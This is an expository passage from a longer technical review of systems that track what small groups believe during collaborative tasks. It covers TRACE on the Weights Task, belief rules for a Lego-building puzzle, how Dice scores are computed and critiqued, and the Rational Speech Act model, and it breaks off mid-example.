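Researchers have developed much of this technology on the Weights Task, which Khebour, Brutti and colleagues (2024) describe in *When Text and Speech are Not Enough*. Three people sit at a round table with a balance scale and five coloured blocks. They know that the red block weighs 10 grams, and they use the scale to find the weights of the others (blue is 10 grams, green 20, purple 30 and yellow 50). When they settle on a weight, they put the block in the matching cell of a worksheet. The group then works out the weight of a sixth block from the pattern in the first five, without the scale. The dataset contains about 170 minutes of video of ten groups.

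All three participants see the same blocks and the same scale, so they have no private information, unlike the directors in the Lego puzzle. An agent therefore only has to follow what the group says and agrees on. The task has one right answer, which all ten groups found. *A Methodological Framework for Capturing Cognitive-Affective States in Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes a later version in which an AI agent joined some of the groups to make them pause and reflect.

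### From sound and video to a statement

*TRACE* (VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that follows a group live as it does the Weights Task. The system can run on a gaming laptop with one microphone and one depth camera because its designers chose models small and fast enough to run at the same time.

The first step is speech recognition, for which TRACE uses a version of OpenAI's Whisper. Software also has to divide the sound into utterances, which is difficult when people talk over one another. Venkatesha, Bradford and Blanchard (2025), in *Dude, where's my utterance?*, compared Google's automatic segmentation of the Weights Task recordings with segmentation by hand. People found 2,482 utterances and Google's software found 1,824, or 26.5% fewer. In 518 cases, the software had merged two or more utterances into one. If one person says "green's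 twenty" and another says "no, wait", merging makes the claim and the objection look like one remark by one speaker.

Venkatesha and colleagues found that merging utterances did little harm to detecting general signs of teamwork, such as sharing ideas or resolving conflicts. With human transcripts, automatic segmentation lowered the average score only from 0.744 to 0.740, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Automatic transcription lowered it more, to 0.698. But each merged segment counted as showing every sign shown by its parts, and the test did not require identifying the speaker. Merged utterances would cause more problems for an agent that needs to know who accepted a claim.

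Next, the agent has to identify the speaker, which is easier if each person wears a microphone. It must also match the voice to a body in the video, or it won't know whose pointing goes with the words. The camera software for the Weights Task numbers the bodies it detects, but if it loses track of someone and detects them again, it gives them a new number. An agent that relied on these numbers could create a record for a fourth person in a group of three.

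To find out what someone is pointing at, TRACE detects an extended finger and projects a cone from it into the three-dimensional scene. The cone widens from a radius of 4 cm at the near end to 7 cm at the far end, and any block inside it is a possible target. TRACE estimates gaze in a similar way, from a line that starts between the ears and runs through the nose. It uses gaze only as secondary evidence, because people are always looking at something, whether or not it matters to them. In a newer test, *CoMind* (2026), vision-language models must find the object that two people are attending to together and name the cue that shows it. Training open models on its recordings improved them substantially.

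TRACE then combines pointing with speech to resolve phrases like "that one". It replaces the pronoun with the name of the block, a technique called dense paraphrasing. For example, "So, that's more than 20" becomes "So, purple block's more than 20." If the speaker says "these", TRACE looks for more than one block.

The fifth step is to extract the proposition, the claim about the blocks that the words express. People can express the same claim in many ways, so TRACE compares each paraphrased utterance with a list of possible claims, such as green = 20 or red < blue + green. The list has 5,005 entries, but the recorded groups expressed only 128 of them. A network built on BERT, an early language model, scores how well each candidate matches the utterance. VanderHoeven and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten ways of saying each of the 128 claims to give the network more training examples.

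Finally, the agent has to classify the speaker's stance. TRACE labels an utterance as a statement, an acceptance, a doubt or none of these, based on the words and the tone of voice. A word like "yeah" may accept someone else's claim or introduce a new one. If someone says only "yeah" or "wait, I don't think so", TRACE links the reply to the last proposition anyone stated.

### Three stores for a group's beliefs

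Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, introduced the record that TRACE keeps. It has three stores:

- Open questions, which the group still has to answer. At the start, there are 25 of these, because each of the five blocks could weigh 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 grams.
- Evidence, which contains propositions that the group has some reason to believe.
- Agreed facts, which contains propositions that everyone in the group is supposed to believe.

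The evidence store can hold contradictory propositions. If one person says the green block weighs 20 grams and another says 30, there is some evidence for both. In TRACE, three rules move a proposition p between the stores:

statement(p): open questions → evidence

acceptance(p): evidence → agreed facts

doubt(p): agreed facts → evidence

The rules come from a branch of logic that studies public announcements. The first time someone announces p, that counts as evidence for it. If someone announces p again when there is already evidence for it, the group comes to believe it. Other rules add logical consequences. For example, if the group agrees that red = 10 and red = blue, these rules add blue = 10.

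In one recorded exchange, Participant 3 puts the red and blue blocks on opposite sides of the scale and says they look "fairly equal". Participant 1 replies, "yeah, I suppose." The table shows how the 2024 rules update the record for the blue block, given that the group already agrees that red = 10.

| Stage | Open questions about blue | Evidence about blue | Agreed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | Is it 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50? | None | red = 10 |
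| After the statement that red = blue | Is it 10? | Not 20, 30, 40 or 50 | red = 10 |
| After the acceptance | None | None | red = 10, blue = 10 |

Participant 3 then says that both blocks weigh 10 grams, and Participant 1 says, "wait, let's see." Khebour and colleagues treat this exchange inconsistently. Their rules make blue = 10 a fact as soon as Participant 1 accepts that the two blocks are equal. But when they discuss how people labelled the exchange, they treat Participant 3's claim as mere evidence, because nobody has accepted it. Participant 1's hesitation suggests that at least one group member hadn't yet reached the conclusion that the rules recorded as a shared fact.

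If blue = 10 was a fact, TRACE's rule moves it back to evidence when Participant 1 doubts it. *Exploring the Effects of Multimodal Features on a Machine Learning Knowledge Tracker* (Khebour, 2026) describes a stricter rule that makes any doubted proposition an open question again. TRACE's rule seems better here because the scale is still balanced and Participant 1 only wants to check. The stricter rule would make more sense if someone noticed that the scale was broken.

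### How researchers score the record

To test a tracker, researchers compare its stores with the stores they get by applying the same rules to labels written by people. They usually report the Dice score, which measures how far two sets overlap. For sets A and B,

Dice(A, B) = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| is the number of items in A and A ∩ B contains the items in both. The score is 0 if the sets share nothing and 1 if they are identical.

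Suppose the correct facts are red = 10 and blue = 10, and the correct evidence is green = 20. A tracker finds all three propositions but puts blue = 10 in the evidence store. Its fact store then holds only one of the two correct facts, so it scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. The evidence store also scores 0.67. If researchers combine facts and evidence before scoring, the score is 1. A high combined score with low separate scores therefore suggests that the tracker found the right propositions but misjudged how far the group had accepted some of them.

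Two features of the score affect the results below. First, a tracker that does nothing leaves all 25 questions open. If 20 of them really are open, it scores 2 × 20 / (25 + 20) = 0.89, so a high score for open questions may show little skill. Second, if the group has not agreed on anything and the tracker correctly records no facts, both sets are empty and the formula divides by zero. VanderHoeven and colleagues count this as 0, which lowers the average for facts.

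### Results with prepared recordings

Khebour and colleagues tested their 2024 tracker on each of the ten groups after training it on the other nine. With all the available inputs, including speech, gestures and actions, the average Dice score was 0.78 for open questions, 0.57 for evidence and 0.43 for facts. Facts and evidence together scored 0.89. Scores varied widely between groups, from 0.06 to 0.99 for evidence and from 0 to 0.79 for facts.

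These results came from recordings in which people had already transcribed the speech, labelled the gestures and actions, and worked out which block each pronoun meant. The tracker also took the proposition behind each utterance from the human labels, which explains much of the high combined score. When Khebour and colleagues extracted propositions from the text automatically, the method did poorly on sentences about several blocks. For example, when a speaker in Group 5 said that red and blue were "both ten in theory ten ten twenty", the method extracted red = 20, green = 40 and purple = 10.

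The test therefore mainly measured how well the tracker recognised stance, and the tracker was not very good at this. Its F1 score, weighted by how common each stance was, averaged 0.61. Of the 271 utterances with a stance label, 195 were statements, 61 were acceptances and 15 were doubts. Always answering "statement" would score about 0.60 on these utterances taken together. The tracker did recognise some acceptances, because its fact store would otherwise have stayed empty. Recognising stance is also difficult for people. Two annotators who labelled the recordings had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement.

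Gestures and actions mattered much more in some groups than in others. In Group 10, people said things like "ten and ten" while pointing at blocks or moving them. The group's score for facts was 0 when the tracker classified stance from words alone, but 0.79 when it used all the inputs. In Group 2, using all the inputs slightly lowered the score for facts, from 0.53 to 0.48. Across the ten groups, the extra inputs raised the average score for facts from 0.30 to 0.43 but barely changed the other scores.

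### Results in real time

TRACE had to do all of this automatically during the conversation and also decide which utterances expressed a stance. VanderHoeven and colleagues tested it on recordings of the four groups that had complete human labels. The table compares TRACE's Dice scores with those of the 2024 tracker when it used all its inputs.

| Store and system | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
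|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, 2024 tracker | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Open questions, TRACE | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Evidence, 2024 tracker | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Evidence, TRACE | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Agreed facts, 2024 tracker | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Agreed facts, TRACE | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Evidence and facts together, 2024 tracker | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
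| Evidence and facts together, TRACE | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

TRACE did as well as the earlier tracker only on open questions, and even there not in Group 1. It scored 0 for facts in three of the four groups. In Groups 4 and 5, it labelled too many utterances as statements and too few as acceptances, so correct propositions reached the evidence store and stayed there.

Khebour later tested nine versions of TRACE on the same groups. The best version that needed no human labels also used tone of voice, signs of teamwork and whether an utterance contained a proposition. It averaged 0.56 for open questions, 0.21 for evidence, 0.10 for facts and 0.41 for evidence and facts together, compared with 0.33 for the last of these in the 2025 version. Khebour's thesis is from 2026, but the system relied on Whisper and BERT, which are much older, so its scores don't show what current models could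 do.

Large language models can also keep the record. VanderHoeven and colleagues cite results from 2024 in which GPT-4o averaged 0.49 for facts in these four groups, but people had already marked where the acceptances were. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) prompts a GPT model to read a simulated Weights Task conversation and list what all the participants believe about the blocks. This avoids the problems of hearing and seeing, because the conversation is already text labeled with the speakers' names.

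### How errors spread

Each step of TRACE depends on earlier ones, so a small mistake can have large effects. If someone says "that" while pointing at the green block and the speech recogniser writes "the", TRACE has no pronoun to replace with the block's name and may fail to extract any proposition, even though it detected the gesture correctly.

A mistake about a gesture can cause the same loss. In one recording, a participant said "it bounced twice" while pointing at the green block with the right hand. TRACE missed this gesture and wrongly detected pointing by the left hand. When VanderHoeven and colleagues supplied the correct gesture, TRACE took "it" to mean the green block, which later helped it record the statement that green = 20.

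They repeated this kind of correction throughout the four recordings, replacing one automatic input at a time with human labels. The average combined score for facts and evidence rose from 0.33 to 0.42 with human transcripts, to 0.43 with human pointing labels and to 0.35 with human labels for the blocks' positions. By this measure, better detection of pointing would help about as much as better speech recognition, which VanderHoeven and colleagues emphasise. In Group 2, however, the combined score fell with human transcripts, because the transcribers had left out some overlapping speech that the automatic system caught.

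Khebour found that an error in one step can also make another step harmful. With human transcripts, replacing pronouns with block names raised the combined score from 0.48 to 0.51. With automatic transcripts, it lowered the score from 0.40 to 0.37. Adding detailed gesture descriptions to the best automatic version also lowered its score, from 0.41 to 0.32. People had labelled 326 gestures in the four recordings, but the live system extracted only eight, which left few to describe.

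TRACE looks for a stance only when someone speaks, so it never records a silent nod as an acceptance. Detecting nods would only partly solve this, because an agent that treated every nod as agreement with the last claim would often be wrong. Khebour counted 29 gestures meaning "yes" that accompanied utterances with a stance label, and 10 of them accompanied an acceptance while 19 accompanied a statement.

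TRACE can also lose a correct proposition by mislabelling the stance. In a demonstration, someone said, "okay, I guess this one's 10." TRACE correctly identified the red block and extracted red = 10, but labelled the utterance as an acceptance instead of a statement. An acceptance can only move a proposition out of the evidence store, and red = 10 was not there yet, so TRACE did not add it to the facts. Recording a fact that the group has not accepted is more dangerous. If a tracker wrongly records that the group has accepted red = blue, the 2024 rules make blue = 10 a fact and remove every other possible weight. An agent using this record might then stop checking a weight that nobody has agreed on.

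### Why silence is hard to read

In the exchange about the blue block, Participant 3 made a claim and Participant 1 accepted it. Participant 2 said nothing, but the rules still treated the claim as something all three believed, because the logic of public announcements assumes that everyone hears an announcement and believes it. In a real group, someone who says nothing may agree, or may be reading the worksheet, struggling to follow the conversation or waiting to object.

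But an agent cannot ignore silent agreement. The annotators found 195 statements but only 61 spoken acceptances, and every group still finished with the right weights. People probably accepted many claims without saying so, although some statements were repetitions and one "yeah" can settle several claims. An agent that waited for all three people to agree aloud would record almost no facts. In *Multimodal Common Ground Annotation for Partial Information Collaborative Problem Solving*, Zhu lists implicit agreement as one difficulty of labelling speech and gestures in a building task with private information.

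An agent can use what happens next to help interpret silence. If Participant 2 puts the green block in the worksheet's 20-gram cell, that is good evidence that Participant 2 accepts the weight. Continuing with the next step can also show acceptance, as it did for Clark and Krych's directors. However, even a brief silence from a director could mean that the builder was wrong, so an agent needs to know what response people would expect at that moment.

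People can see the same things without agreeing about them. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested vision-language models on the Map Task, in which one person describes a route to another who has a slightly different map. For 13,077 examples, the models had to classify whether the two people had understood an expression in the same way. Showing the models the maps improved their overall performance, but also made them more likely to label misunderstandings as shared understanding. The effect was clearest in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and appeared to varying degrees in four other models. A model could make the same mistake in the Weights Task by treating a balanced scale that everyone can see as proof that everyone has accepted that the blocks are equal.

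One remedy is to keep separate stores for each person, which Khebour and colleagues suggested in 2024 and VanderHoeven and colleagues listed as future work for TRACE. *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (2025) uses recordings of four Weights Task groups, with human labels for the beliefs each participant asserted through speech, gesture, gaze and action. A tracker with separate stores could record that Participants 1 and 3 agree that the red and blue blocks weigh the same, and leave Participant 2's view open until Participant 2 reveals it through words or actions.

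## Tracking beliefs when each person holds a private view

In the Lego puzzle, an agent needs a separate record of each person's beliefs because each director can see something the others cannot. The puzzle was also designed to give directors real grounds to disagree. Zhu explains that disagreements were rare in the Weights Task, where every weighing had a clear result. A group that had finished that task also knew the answers and could not do it again, whereas the puzzle has a new target each session.

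### How people annotated the recordings

Zhu and colleagues annotated speech, block moves and gestures separately and then merged the results. For speech, people corrected an automatic transcript while watching the video, then noted every claim about how two blocks were placed relative to each other. If Director 2 described a small blue block as next to a green one, the annotation was

nextto(BlueShortBlock, GreenShortBlock), D2's side

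along with the time and the speaker. Most talk contained no such claim. The ten groups produced 3,112 utterances but only 307 of these propositions.

To label the moves, annotators watched the video and rebuilt the structure block by block in a program with a grid and a 3D view. Software then compared each state of the board with the one before and recorded a "put" if a block had appeared or a "remove" if one had disappeared. Zhu had hoped to reconstruct the board with automatic object detection, but this was too difficult because the blocks were small and packed closely together.

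Annotators recorded who made each gesture, what it referred to and whom it was for. A nod or head shake counted as evidence of belief on its own, but other gestures, such as pointing, counted only when they fitted something people said or did at about the same time.

Two people annotated each kind of evidence. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.971 for speech and 0.893 for the structure. Agreement on the structure was lowest in Group 10, at 0.587, because the annotators recorded the same blocks in different grid positions. For gestures, Zhu and colleagues used an F1 score that measures how much two descriptions of meaning overlap. It averaged 0.495 over all the gestures that either annotator marked and 0.845 over those that both marked. The annotators therefore mostly agreed on what a gesture meant when both noticed it, but often only one of them did.

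The experiments used every gesture that either annotator had marked. Zhu and colleagues assumed that merging the annotations would remove irrelevant gestures, because these would not line up with any speech or move. This assumption is reasonable for fidgeting, but a slight nod that only one annotator noticed may be the only sign that a director accepted a block.

The agreement figure for speech may be slightly too high. Agreement was perfect in six of the ten groups, and Zhu describes an earlier procedure in which a language model drafted the propositions and a person corrected them. If both annotators started from the same draft, some of their agreement came from the draft.

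Speakers say "the red one", but the annotations need to identify a particular block, such as rs2, the second red square block. During merging, software filled in these names by looking ahead to what the builder did, which an agent at the table cannot do. This step can also hide misunderstandings. If a director means a red block that is already on the board and the builder picks up a new one, the annotation may record the new block as the one the director meant.

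### The three rules

The merged annotations feed a set of rules that work out who believes what. B_x φ means that person x believes φ, where φ is a relation between two blocks. There are three ways to acquire a belief:

- Seeing is believing. What people perceive updates what they believe.
- Acting is believing. A builder who puts one block on another believes that it goes there.
- Saying is believing. A person who states a relation believes it.

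Annotators also labelled whether each speaker accepted, doubted or denied a relation. They agreed on these labels much more (kappa = 0.809) than annotators did on stance in the Weights Task (kappa = 0.50).

A relation becomes common ground as soon as two people accept it:

CG_{a,b} φ whenever B_a φ and B_b φ

The label lists the people who share the belief, so the record can show that two directors agree while the third has yet to commit. This improves on the Weights Task rules, which assumed that everyone believed whatever one person stated and another accepted. If someone on the list expresses doubt, the rules temporarily remove that person from it. If someone denies the relation, the rules delete the shared belief.

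The exchange in which Director 3 told the builder that "the bottom one is green" can illustrate the rules. Suppose Director 3 means that a green block belongs under the long yellow one, and call this relation φ. The builder first removed a red block. For the table, suppose that the builder then puts the yellow block on a green one, and that Director 1 watches and later has doubts.

| Event | Rule | Who believes φ | Common ground on φ |
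|---|---|---|---|
| Director 3 says the bottom block is green | Saying | Director 3 | None |
| The builder puts the yellow block on a green one | Acting | Director 3, builder | Director 3 and builder |
| Director 1 watches this happen | Seeing | Directors 1 and 3, builder | Directors 1 and 3 and builder |
| Director 1 says, "wait, is that right?" | Doubt | Director 3, builder | Director 3 and builder |

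### Where the rules fail

In the rule about seeing, φ could mean either that the yellow block is on a green one now or that it belongs there in the target, and the rule does not distinguish the two. Director 1 can see the yellow block on a green one while looking at a picture that shows it doesn't belong there. This problem hardly arose in the Weights Task, because a balanced scale is evidence about the weights themselves, whereas the board in the puzzle is only evidence of what the builder has done so far. The rule also fails when a director who could have seen a move was looking at a tablet.

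A builder's actions are a poor guide to their beliefs when they are experimenting. The builders in Clark and Krych's study often held a block over a spot to ask whether it belonged there, and a builder with no picture has even more reason to try something and wait for a reaction. The rule would record that attempt as a belief. Removing a block is just as ambiguous. The builder in the real exchange removed the red block to reach the one beneath it, so the move does not show that anyone thought the red block was wrong.

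People can also say things that are false, or true things that others misunderstand. A director may misread the tablet, or say "left" to a builder who sees the wall from behind. The rules record a belief in whatever relation the annotators took the words to express. If two people use the same words for different positions, the rules will record common ground that does not exist.

Requiring only two people to agree creates a different problem, because two people can accept the same relation without either knowing that the other does. If Director 1 describes a corner while Director 2 is busy with a tablet, and Director 2 describes the same corner a minute later, the rules list both as accepting the same relation. By the usual definition, they share a belief but don't yet have common ground.

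Denials are a problem for the opposite reason. If Director 1 says the lower block is not green, the rules delete φ (the claim that it is green) for everyone, even though Director 3's picture still shows a green block. In a puzzle with private views, an agent most needs to remember at this point that Director 3 believes φ and Director 1 does not, because they may be looking at different blocks.

### The four experiments

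Zhu and colleagues tested three language models on nine of the annotated groups and saved the failed group for a separate test. They chose Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, small open models from 2024 and 2025, to fit a limited budget. For the third entry, they used two OpenAI models from 2025, starting with GPT-5-mini and switching to GPT-5 when the smaller model left out parts of its answer.

In the first two experiments, the models had to describe the structure after each turn, first from the builder's moves alone and then from all the annotations, including speech and gestures. In the third, the researchers used the rules, without a language model, to work out the common ground and checked how well it matched the structure on the board. In the fourth, the models received all the annotations and had to list the group's shared beliefs, which the researchers compared with the output of the rules.

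A turn ran from one change in common ground, as calculated by the rules, to the next. Each cell gives the average Dice score over turns, then the score for the whole dialogue, which compares the final prediction with the final state.

| Experiment | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini/GPT-5 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure from moves | 0.219 / 0.049 | 0.276 / 0.107 | 0.382 / 0.159 | not tested |
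| 2. Structure from all annotations | 0.118 / 0.471 | 0.139 / 0.668 | 0.029 / 0.250 | not tested |
| 3. Structure from calculated common ground | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.062 / 0.369 |
| 4. Common ground, compared with the rules | 0.140 / 0.221 | 0.115 / 0.138 | 0.288 / 0.363 | reference |

Scores varied widely between groups. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B's score for the whole dialogue ranged from 0.516 to 0.903, and GPT's ranged from 0 to 0.696. Group 9 was easy for nearly every method, but even there the match between the models' lists of shared beliefs and the rules' lists never exceeded 0.43.

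### Why speech and gestures had opposite effects

Adding speech and gestures lowered every model's score for single turns but raised it for the whole dialogue. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra evidence is mostly noise within a turn but becomes useful when a model has the whole conversation as context.

A simpler reason to expect a result like this is that directors describe the target, while the score depends on what is on the board at each turn. Suppose Director 1 says in turn 5 that a green block goes in the middle of the bottom row, and the builder puts it there in turn 7. A model that adds the block to the structure in turn 5 is wrong for two turns and right at the end. Speech would therefore lower the scores for individual turns and raise the final score, even if the model understood every word. The block names would strengthen this effect, since they come from moves that the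 builder has not made yet.

The two experiments also required different kinds of answer. In the first, a model filled in a three-by-three grid for each director's view, and software converted the grids into relations. In the second, the model listed the relations directly. Nearly all the final scores in the first experiment are multiples of 1/27, as they would be if each of the 27 squares in the three grids were marked separately. With that marking, a model that drew a whole wall one column too far to the left could lose almost every point, even with most of the blocks in the right arrangement. A list of relations such as "the red block is on the green one" would still be correct.

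The models may also have lacked the information needed to fill in the grids. One example move annotation from Zhu and colleagues, "put(rs1, on(base)), D1's side", places a red block on the bottom layer without specifying the column. If the models received moves in this form, some of their errors were unavoidable. With full coordinates, a short program could replay the moves and get a perfect score, so the experiment tests bookkeeping and has little to do with understanding people.

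The evidence and the form of the answer changed together, so how much speech and gestures affected the results is unknown. Repeating the second experiment with only the moves as evidence, while still asking for a list of relations, would measure their effect.

### Why the fixed rules compared well with GPT

The rules predicted the structure better than GPT, scoring 0.062 against 0.029 for turns and 0.369 against 0.250 for the whole dialogue, but the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.2). Both of the small open models beat the rules, and Qwen3-4B's final score of 0.668 was nearly twice the rules' score. The rules' lead over GPT therefore mostly reflects GPT's poor performance.

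GPT scored exactly 0 in Groups 4 and 5, which accounts for about half of the gap in the final scores. Without those groups, its average rises to 0.32, compared with 0.38 for the rules. GPT had been the best of the three models at following moves, so a score of exactly 0 for a whole dialogue suggests a problem with the form of its answers. GPT-5-mini was already known to leave things out of structured output. The rules never have this problem because they use the same names and relations as the annotations. The rules also started with people's judgements about who accepted or doubted what, and making those judgements is the hardest part of the work.

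The rules were also at a disadvantage because they predict that a block is in place only if at least two people seem to have accepted it, so they miss any block that the builder placed without comment. Their low score also shows that, in practice, the rule for seeing did not lead the software to credit everyone at the table with believing every placement they could see. If it had, the common ground would have contained the whole board, and the rules would have scored close to 1.

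### What the scores measure

Zhu and colleagues sent the models no video or audio, partly to protect the participants' privacy, so none of these experiments tested whether a model can interpret either. People had already corrected the transcripts, interpreted the gestures and recorded every block. In these respects, the models' inputs were better than anything an agent could produce live, and the block names included information that a live agent would not yet have.

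A more serious limitation is that Zhu and colleagues use the board as a proxy for belief. They treat the structure after each turn as an observable record of what the group has agreed, since people negotiate where each block goes. This is plausible over a whole session that ends in success, because the three directors have to approve the result. It is much less plausible halfway through, when the builder may have misheard and a director's silence may not mean agreement. The second experiment tests only whether the red block is there, so a model would not score higher for correctly inferring that only two people accepted it.

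The fourth experiment comes closer to measuring belief, but it scores models against the output of the rules, which has all the weaknesses described above. When a model and the rules disagree, the score cannot show which is wrong. For example, a model that correctly inferred that a builder was only trying out a position would lose points.

None of the four experiments measured how accurately a model inferred each person's beliefs. This is surprising, because the annotators had labelled every speaker's stance with good agreement. Researchers could have asked a model whether Director 2 accepted φ and checked the answer against those labels. That test would have covered only the beliefs people expressed. The experiments also didn't test whether a model could infer what a director could see on the tablet but had not yet mentioned, although this information was available from the target structure.

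### The group that failed

Zhu and colleagues ran the last three experiments separately on Group 7, the group that never built a correct structure. Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B did worse at predicting the structure from all the annotations than they had for any of the nine successful groups, with final scores of 0.182 and 0.298 respectively. GPT scored 0.055.

However, Qwen3-4B and GPT scored a perfect 1.000 at listing the group's shared beliefs, for individual turns and for the whole dialogue. Llama 3.2-3B scored 0.334 for turns and 0.500 for the whole dialogue. The best average on this task for the successful groups had been 0.363.

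Zhu and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to the group's confusion. The participants were so unsure about the task and what each of them knew that the rules yielded very little common ground, and the models also listed few or no shared beliefs. The researchers conclude that the models seem able to detect when common ground is missing.

The evidence that a model can detect missing common ground is thin. TRACE's designers gave a score of 0 when both lists were empty. If both were empty in any of Group 7's turns, Zhu and colleagues must have given a score of 1, and a model that always answered "nothing" would get full marks on those turns. The lists cannot have been empty throughout, because the rules' common ground matched part of the structure, with scores of 0.250 for turns and 0.226 at the end. But agreeing on a very short list is much easier than agreeing on a long one. To show that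 a model has this ability, researchers would need to test it on several confused groups and check that its lists shrink for those groups and grow for the others.

Group 7 is also a good argument against using the board to measure belief. The builder made 182 moves, so there was usually something on the board, but the group agreed on almost nothing.

### Work since then

Zhu and colleagues presented their results in May 2026. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the four experiments with newer models or with the raw video, though later work has addressed parts of the problem.

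*Toward Vision-Language Models as AI Tutors in Physical STEM Manipulation* (Jung and Blanchard, 2026) used 19 of the recorded sessions to test models on images. In each of 421 cases, a model saw a sheet of the available blocks, the structure before and after a move, and the goal. It had to identify the move and judge whether the result matched the goal. Open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters identified up to 93.8% of the moves when they also received a structured description of the board, but their judgements of the result were no better than chance. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash judged the result correctly in 80 to 93% of cases.

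These scores make it doubtful that the 2025 models' weak results on structure still apply, although comparing two pictures is easier than following a whole session. The test did not measure how well the models track beliefs. They could see the goal, which no one at the table can, and they received no speech or gestures. Jung and Blanchard plan to add both.

Most tests of newer models on the puzzle use the text-only simulation. VanderHoeven and colleagues chose it because a recording cannot show what would have happened if a director had spoken more clearly. *ECHO* (2026), a method for training language agents, also uses the simulation. It defines the builder's belief as the set of target structures that the builder cannot yet rule out, each with a probability. Unlike the three rules, this definition separates the target from the board. But the method estimates the belief from the builder's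 actions and mainly rewards progress towards the correct structure, so a builder who makes a lucky guess would appear to have learned something.

Scoring from each person's point of view has begun with the Map Task. In *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026), three language models detected trouble more reliably when they saw one participant's map than when they saw both, partly because the question was easier. With only the route-giver's map, a model just had to notice that "the van" could refer to two vans. The researchers list the Lego puzzle as a next step and want annotations that distinguish people who truly agree from those who silently go along.

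Another approach is to ask people what they believe. Venkatesha and Blanchard (2026), in *Modeling Epistemic Vigilance in Collaborative Problem Solving*, criticise current trackers, including TRACE, for treating agreement as success even if the group has agreed on something false. They are collecting data from Secret Hitler, a game in which a few players have hidden roles and mislead the rest. After each round, every player reports what they believe about the others' roles and what they think the others believe about them. In one pilot session, none of the four cooperative players correctly identified a particular opponent in any of nine rounds. If two of them had said they trusted this player, the puzzle's rules would have recorded that trust as common ground, accurately describing the group's belief even though the trust was misplaced.

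The same method could work for the Lego puzzle. Every few minutes, the researchers could stop the session and have each person mark on a private grid which blocks they were sure of and which ones they thought the builder had understood. The interruptions would change the conversation, since a director who has to think about what the builder knows may then explain what the builder has missed. But the grids would give the researchers a record of each person's beliefs that doesn't depend on the board or on what people said.

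## Inferring a speaker's private view from their words

The rules for the Lego puzzle record only what people reveal by speaking, acting or watching. Much of what a director knows appears only on the tablet, so an agent that cannot see the tablet has to infer the picture from the director's words. If Director 1 asks for "the other green one", for example, the picture probably contains at least two green blocks, although Director 1 hasn't said how many.

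### Bayes' rule over possible views

An agent can make this kind of inference by listing the views a speaker might have, giving each a probability, and updating the probabilities after every remark. For a view v and an utterance u, Bayes' rule is

P(v | u) = P(u | v) · P(v) / Σ P(u | v′) · P(v′)

P(v) is the prior, the probability of the view before the remark. P(u | v) is the likelihood, the probability that someone who sees that view would say these words. Dividing by the sum over every view on the list makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

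Suppose the agent thinks Director 1's picture is equally likely to contain one green block or two. It expects to hear "the other green one" in 10% of requests from a director who sees two, and in 1% from a director who sees one. After hearing this phrase, the agent can calculate the probability of two green blocks as 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91%. Only the ratio of the two percentages matters, so the result would be the same if both were ten times smaller.

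The hard part is estimating the likelihood. An agent can calculate it from a theory of how people choose words, learn it from recordings, or get it from a language model.

### The Rational Speech Act model

In the Rational Speech Act model, speakers choose words by considering how a listener would interpret them, and listeners interpret words by considering why a speaker would choose them. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three layers. The first is a literal listener, L0, who takes words at face value:

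L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) · T(u, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and T(u, s) is 1 if the utterance u is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The literal listener rules out every state in which the utterance is false and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

The second layer is a speaker, S1, who knows the state and wants the literal listener to identify it:

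S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α · (log L0(s | u) − C(u)))

log L0(s | u) is higher when the words make the listener more confident of the right state. C(u) is a penalty on the utterance, for example for its length. α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option. When α is 0, the speaker chooses at random. Most published models use values up to about 20.

The third layer is the pragmatic listener, L1, who applies Bayes' rule with the speaker as the likelihood:

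L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S1(u | s)

Suppose three loose blocks are on the table: a long blue one, a short blue one and a long green one. A director who may use only one word says "blue". The literal listener gives each blue block a probability of 50%. The pragmatic listener also considers what else the director could have said. "Short" would have identified the short blue block, so with α = 1 and no costs, a director who wanted that block would say "short" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. A director who wanted the long blue block would say "blue" half the time, because "long" is just as ambiguous. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the long blue block a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33), or 60%. With α = 3, this rises to 82%.

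This speaker knows everything relevant, but a director knows only one wall. Another version of the model handles speakers with partial knowledge. If x is what the speaker has observed, then

S1(u | x) ∝ exp(α · Σ P(s | x) · (log L0(s | u) − C(u)))

The speaker now averages over all the states that fit x, what they have observed. Scontras and colleagues give the example of someone who sees an empty plate with pizza crumbs on John's desk and says that John ate some of the pizza. "Some" would suggest that John left the rest only if the speaker had also looked in the box, because otherwise they could not have known. A listener can also infer x from the words. For example, "John ate all of the pizza" makes it more likely that the speaker looked in the box.

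For a builder, x is the picture on a director's tablet. VanderHoeven and colleagues studied how well language models cooperate in this way in the simulated puzzle.

### Two descriptions of one corner block

Suppose a block sits at the corner where Director A's wall meets Director B's. It could be short, long along A's wall, or long along B's wall. The agent starts with a probability of 1/3 for each option. A says "short" and B says "long". Each director correctly reports the face they can see 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

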